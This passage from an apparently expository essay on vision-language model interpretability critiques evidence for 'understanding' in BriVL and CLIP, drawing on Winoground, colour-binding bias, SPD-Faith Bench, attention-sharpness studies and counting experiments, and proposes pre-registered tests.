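The truck experiment is a good model to follow because each step could have shown the idea to be wrong. Its steps apply equally to heat maps and to generated pictures:

1. **Hypothesis.** Turn what the map suggests into a claim about a feature and the model's answers, such as "CLIP uses writing to tell types of truck apart". "CLIP looks at the right place" is too vague to test.
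2. **Prediction.** Before running anything, write down which change to the images should alter the accuracy, in which direction, and for which classes or models it should make no difference.
3. **Intervention.** Change the feature and leave as much else as possible alone. Make a control change of similar size, and if possible change the model as well as the images.
4. **Measured change across a dataset.** Count how many answers change over all the relevant images, not just the ones that suggested the idea, and compare this with the control and with a model that shouldn't depend on the feature.

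The last two steps are best done with new images, since a feature that stands out in a handful of maps may be a peculiarity of those photographs. The size of the change matters as much as its direction. If accuracy falls from 85% to 80% when a feature is removed, the feature affects some answers, but the model gets most of them right without it. Before ruling a feature out because of a small change, one should also remove it together with its likely substitutes, such as the sector and the stands around it.

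## Reading a map or picture as evidence of understanding

Fei and colleagues also use BriVL's pictures to support a much larger claim, that training on images and text "can make a giant stride towards AGI", or artificial general intelligence. They regard the pictures as BriVL's version of the scenes people often see in their minds when they hear a word or a sentence, and they call this imagination. Their claims that BriVL has common sense rest mainly on the clock for "time" and the ballpark seen from above.

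### From a clock to common sense

Spelled out, the argument from the clock has four steps:

1. The picture for "time" contains a clock, which the prompt doesn't mention.
2. No other trained model helped to make the picture, so the link between time and clocks comes from BriVL.
3. Getting from an abstract idea to a concrete object that stands for it takes common sense.
4. BriVL has therefore learned some common sense.

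The first two steps are fairly solid, although more runs from different starting images would help. The third is the weak one. Someone who knows what clocks are for can get from "time" to a clock, but so can a program that has only counted how often words and objects appear together. Suppose such a program has stored these invented values:

| | Clock | Grass | Flask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "time" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
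| "nature" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "science" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If a program scores an image by averaging the values that a table gives for the objects in it, the best image for "time" contains only a clock. But the table doesn't include the fact that a clock can be wrong, or that time also passes in a room without one.

BriVL's training reinforces this kind of link whenever it helps match an image with its text. Fei and colleagues argue that BriVL had to work out complicated relations because its texts and images were only loosely connected. But loosely matched data also pairs many abstract words with concrete objects, and the counting program could form the link from those pairings alone.

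The ballpark argument also assumes that BriVL worked out the view from above without having learned it from similar images. That assumption is doubtful. Even if it is correct, BriVL may have combined two associations, one for ballparks and one between "viewed from above" and flat, map-like layouts. Combining them would be a real ability, but more modest than reasoning.

Fei and colleagues also point to scenes that are rare or don't exist, such as "blazing sea" and "castle in the clouds". BriVL and VQGAN produced fitting pictures for these, and Fei and colleagues take this as evidence that BriVL hadn't simply memorised its training data. That seems right, although fantasy art contains plenty of castles in clouds. But a picture with a castle and some clouds satisfies the prompt, so BriVL may have needed only the two nouns. "Clouds in a castle" would be a harder test. The same problem applies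 to a line of ancient poetry about peach blossoms outside a bamboo grove, which Fei and colleagues think BriVL understood well. They mention bamboo and pink flowers in the picture, but don't say whether the flowers were outside the grove.

Their best evidence comes from questions with right and wrong answers. On Visual7W, a set of photographs with multiple-choice questions, BriVL answered 80.67% of the questions correctly after pre-training and further training on the task, while the same network trained only on the task answered 72.16% correctly. Asked why a train looked blurry, the pre-trained model chose "Moving fast" and the other chose "It's raining". Fei and colleagues again see hints of common sense, but most people would choose "Moving fast" without seeing the photograph. The comparison doesn't include a model that receives the questions alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain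 came from understanding the images better.

### What an association is worth

BriVL's associations are still not trivial. They let a person search for photographs with an abstract word, and they apply to images the model has never processed. Connecting time with clocks is also part of understanding time.

In some subjects, much of the knowledge consists of associations. Art historians identify saints by attributes such as a lily or an ointment jar, and someone who knows which attributes go with which saints understands a good part of a religious painting. In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) asks what "understanding" could mean for CLIP in this setting, and tests how well seven kinds of heat map locate such things in nearly 2,000 artworks. The best method, CLIP Surgery, produced a box that overlapped well with the hand-drawn one in 30% of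 cases on one collection and 15% on the other. A map that finds the lily shows that CLIP connects the word "lily" with the flower, but doesn't show whether it associates the flower with a saint.

A defender of association could add that a single link between "time" and clocks is shallow, but a model that also links time with calendars, ageing faces, lengthening shadows and melting ice has something closer to a concept, because the links constrain one another. On this view, a model with enough links needs nothing more to understand the concept.

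We can accept most of this and still reject the inference from the clock to common sense. The picture shows only the most common link. If BriVL has the rich set of links that this defence requires, it should get the right answer even when the most common link suggests the wrong one. Both sides can agree on this test, even if they disagree on what to call the result.

### The same words in a different order

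One way to make simple association fail is to keep the words and change how they relate. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, did this with 400 examples, each consisting of two images and two captions. The captions contain the same words, as in "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree", and each fits one of the images. The model scores all four combinations. Here are some invented scores:

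| | Photograph of a tree in a cart | Photograph of a cart in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| "the tree is in the shopping cart" | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| "the shopping cart is in the tree" | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The model scores the right caption higher for each photograph, so it passes what Thrush and colleagues call the text score. It fails the image score because it scores the second photograph higher for both captions. The group score requires it to pass both tests. A model that scored at random would pass the text score 25% of the time, the image score 25% of the time and the group score 16.7% of the time.

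A model that ignored word order would do worse than chance. It would give both captions the same score for any given photograph, so it could never prefer the right caption, and it would choose the same photograph for both captions. A model only slightly sensitive to word order would still usually choose the same photograph for both, which could explain why some real models scored below chance.

Thrush and colleagues tested CLIP and eleven other kinds of model. The models rarely beat chance, and then only barely, while people did well. In one example, two photographs show a lightbulb and some plants, and the captions differ in which surrounds the other. Every model failed on it except one version of ViLLA, which succeeded by a margin of 0.00013.

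Winoground's design also addresses a common criticism of such tests, that a model can pass them without using the image. If a test has one photograph and two captions, "a man is eating a sandwich" and "a sandwich is eating a man", a program can choose correctly just by picking the more plausible sentence. Winoground uses two photographs, and each caption is right for one of them, so a program that always picks the more plausible caption gets one photograph wrong and scores zero.

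A model can fail Winoground for reasons unrelated to word order. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), later work found that 19.5% of Winoground's 400 examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. Some also depend on small objects in low-resolution images. At least 272 examples neither need complex reasoning nor contain unusual text, so scores on those alone would be cleaner evidence.

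### Purple lemons

Changing objects' colours separates the two explanations even more clearly. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, placed pictures of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background and had CLIP complete a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is [mask]" with one of five colours. With a single object in the picture, CLIP was almost always right. With two, its accuracy over 494 pictures fell below the 20% expected from guessing. In about 80% of cases, it chose the other object's colour, such as purple for a lemon beside an aubergine.

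Yamada and colleagues explain this by treating the image and the text as two bags of concepts. CLIP prefers the text that accounts for more of what is in the image, and a word also partly accounts for things it is strongly associated with. Suppose that a direct match counts as 1 and an association as 0.7:

| In the image | "yellow lemon" | "purple lemon" |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Yellow | 1.0 | 0.7 |
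| Aubergine | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Purple | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 3.4 |

"Lemon" already implies yellow, so adding "yellow" gains little, while "purple" brings in the aubergine as well.

This account predicts that CLIP will have no preference between "red lemon" and "green lemon" when the lemon is red and the aubergine green. Neither colour is strongly linked with either object, so each phrase accounts for two of the four concepts. When tested on generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, CLIP chose between the two colours almost at random, as predicted. It recognised the colour of a single object about 80% of the time, so it could tell which colours were present but not which object had which.

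The effect occurs with ordinary photographs as well as artificial pictures. Yamada and colleagues examined 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions about ordinary photographs and attributed about half to the effect. They also found it with parts of objects, such as a person's clothes and a plant's leaves.

A heat map would probably not reveal the mistake. If the map for "purple lemon" is bright on both objects, it correctly shows where the score comes from, but a viewer could easily conclude that CLIP has understood the scene. Grad-ECLIP's map for "white horse" raises the same problem, because the brown horse stayed bright.

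### A kitten chasing a dog

Generated pictures can fail in the same way. When Kazemi and colleagues used the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten", CLIP's picture showed a big kitten chasing a small dog. They take this as a sign that CLIP treats the prompt as a set of separate words. They also cite Yamada and colleagues, who found that shuffling the words of a sentence hardly changes CLIP's score.

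The kitten picture is more informative than BriVL's clock, because a clock for "time" fits both explanations, while a model that properly understood the sentence would be unlikely to swap the roles. But it is only one picture, and a bad optimisation run could also have produced it. It would be better to make 20 pictures for this prompt and 20 for "a big kitten chasing a small dog", then have people who don't know the prompts sort the pictures into two groups. If word order makes no difference to CLIP, they should get about half right. If they sort nearly all of them correctly, the single picture was a fluke. The same test would work for BriVL, for example with "bamboo outside a grove of peach flowers".

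### Models that write their answers

These results come from models that score how well a text fits an image, most of them from CLIP. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* points out that multimodal language models are harder to test on Winoground. One difficulty is that a language model tends to give plausible wording a high probability whatever the image contains.

Yamada and colleagues compared several designs by how strongly each preferred the other object's colour. With A for the share of answers that named the right colour and A* for the share that named the other object's colour, their measure is

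bias = (A* − A + 1) / 2

which is 0.5 if the model favours neither. Models trained to match images with texts, as CLIP is, had the strongest bias. It was weaker in models that generate text, but BLIP and BLIP-2, whose training combined both tasks, still named the other object's colour in 38% to 48% of cases when they wrote captions. Only OFA, trained purely to generate text, showed little or no bias. This suggests that the training task matters, but OFA is a single model and differs from the others in more than its training. All of these models are also several years old.

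*SPD-Faith Bench* tested more recent ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. It uses 3,000 pairs of photographs in which something has a new colour, has moved or is missing. One test has the model answer two questions about the same pair, whether the images are the same and whether they are different. Anyone who understands the two words will not answer yes to both. The table gives the percentage of contradictory answers for some of the 12 models:

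| Model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.5 | 27.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.5 | 37.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 8.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 16.0 | 12.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 23.0 | 10.9 |

For the first four, contradictions became more common as the differences became harder to find. The paper suggests that models guess or rely on language patterns when they can't resolve the difference. The lower rates for the last two on hard pairs don't necessarily mean better perception, because a model that misses the change and answers both times that the images are the same never contradicts itself. In a related test, MiniCPM noticed a difference in only 31.2% of pairs.

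Noticing a difference was also easier than describing it. When each pair had several changes, GLM-4.5V noticed that something had changed in 92.5% of cases, but its written reasoning scored only 58.3% for agreement with the actual changes. The benchmark paper shows examples where attention was on the correct region but the description was wrong. It gives no rate for these cases, so we don't know how much of the gap they explain.

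### Sharp attention and correct answers

If a bright region in the right place doesn't guarantee a correct description, perhaps a sharply focused map is at least a good sign. Mann and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They measured sharpness in two ways. One counts the separate bright areas on the attention map beyond the first. The other is the entropy

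H = −Σ m_s log m_s

where m_s is patch s's share of the attention. H is 0 if all the attention falls on one patch and about 1.39 if four patches share it equally.

Over 3,090 questions, correct answers had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of bright areas in the map and −0.012 with the map's entropy, neither reliably different from zero. Pooling models and tasks can hide a relationship that exists within each of them, but on a test of whether objects were present, sharpness did not predict correctness better than chance in any of the three models. In one example, PaliGemma's attention was tightly focused when it was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, and it wrongly answered no.

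Masking the most-attended patches still lowered the accuracy of LLaVA and PaliGemma by the 8 to 11 percentage points mentioned earlier. The two findings are compatible, because a model can need the patches around a dog's neck to answer the question and still misread what is there. The main results don't compare these drops with those from masking random patches, so some of the damage may come from masking itself.

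The study measures how concentrated attention is, not whether it falls on the right object, so a map focused on the wrong dog counts the same as one focused on the right dog. The study is therefore good evidence, at least for small models, that a focused-looking map is not a reason to trust an answer. It does not show how well attention on the right object predicts a correct answer.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, June 2026) reports the same correlations and the same losses from masking as the May paper. It uses the same models and the same 3,090 questions, and its nine authors include all seven from the May paper. The two papers should count as one study, since the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

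### Teaching CLIP to count

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) shows how maps can support a claim about what a model has learned. According to the paper, ordinary training does little to teach CLIP to count. Captions seldom give exact numbers above six, and in a caption such as "three dogs", the word "dogs" is usually enough to identify the right image. The original CLIP sometimes relied on written digits. For example, when given "nine hearts", it retrieved an image that contained the number 9 and eleven hearts.

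The researchers made the number matter by adding captions with a wrong one. For a photograph of three dogs, CLIP had to prefer "three dogs" to, say, "six dogs". If s is the photograph's score with the true caption and s′ its score with the false one, the added penalty is

−log(e^s / (e^s + e^s′))

The two captions differ in a single word, so CLIP can't reduce this penalty without using the number. The researchers checked the counts with an object detector to make sure the true captions were accurate.

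They then tested the model on 540 new images, 60 for each number from two to ten. For each image, CLIP had to choose among nine captions that differed only in the number, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Version of CLIP | Correct number |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.67% |
| Further training on general images and captions | 32.94% |
| Checked counts, no false captions | 44.26% |
| False captions, unchecked counts | 49.81% |
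| False captions and checked counts | 75.93% |

More training alone made almost no difference. The false captions and the checked counts each helped, and together they helped far more. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed about the same, so learning to count didn't make CLIP worse at recognising objects.

The heat maps, made with Chefer and colleagues' relevance rule, include controls. For an image with five stars among other objects, the researchers drew a map for each number from "two" to "six". The original CLIP highlighted every kind of object, while the retrained model focused on the stars only when the prompt used the correct number, "five". Without the other maps, the one for "five" would have looked just as convincing even if the model highlighted the stars for any number.

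The researchers conclude that the model has learned to connect numbers with quantities and doesn't exploit shortcuts. The first claim is well supported, mostly by the accuracies, since the maps are only a few examples and the relevance rule works rather poorly on CLIP. The second claim is too strong, because the model did poorly when objects were arranged in a grid typical of a different number, which suggests that it partly relies on layout. Nobody tested it on numbers above ten, where a model that had only learned what each quantity looks like should fail.

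### Predicting the outcome first

A test of common sense has to rule out some results in advance, but Fei and colleagues didn't say beforehand what a picture of "time" would have to contain. An hourglass, a sunset or a wrinkled face would probably also have passed, and it's hard to think of a recognisable picture that would have counted against BriVL.

One could test a model's understanding of "time" with minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in only one respect. One pair could be a photograph of a tall candle and a copy edited only to shorten the candle to a stub, with the captions "this candle has been burning for a short time" and "this candle has been burning for a long time". Both captions contain the word "time", so associating that word with clocks doesn't help the model match them to the photographs. Adding a clock to one of the photographs should make no difference to a model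 that understands the situation, but it may distract one that relies on the association.

A model could still pass by having learned that short candles go with "long", so the test needs other processes too. An icicle grows with time while a snowman shrinks, and no rule about size works for both. With 100 such pairs, scored like Winoground's text score, guessing would get about 25 right, and 33 or more would happen by luck less than 5% of the time. The predictions, written down before anyone runs the model, might be these:

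| Change to the test | If the model relies on the usual links | If it can work out how long something has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Add a clock to one photograph | Some answers change | Answers stay the same |
| Use things that grow as well as things that shrink | Right mainly for one kind | Right for both |
| Use processes that captions rarely describe | Close to chance | Still well above chance |

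The last row guards against memorised captions and needs the most care. The researchers should search the training data for similar images as well as the words, because a caption may not mention the process.

Testing the claim about ballparks also requires new combinations of object and viewpoint. If BriVL has learned to change the viewpoint, it should do so for objects that its training images show only from the side, perhaps a merry-go-round or a bandstand. People who don't know the prompts could sort pictures made with and without "viewed from above", then match the aerial ones to aerial photographs of the real objects. If BriVL has a general ability, people should succeed with most of the objects. If it learned the shape of a ballpark from particular images, they should recognise the ballpark but do little better than chance on the rest.
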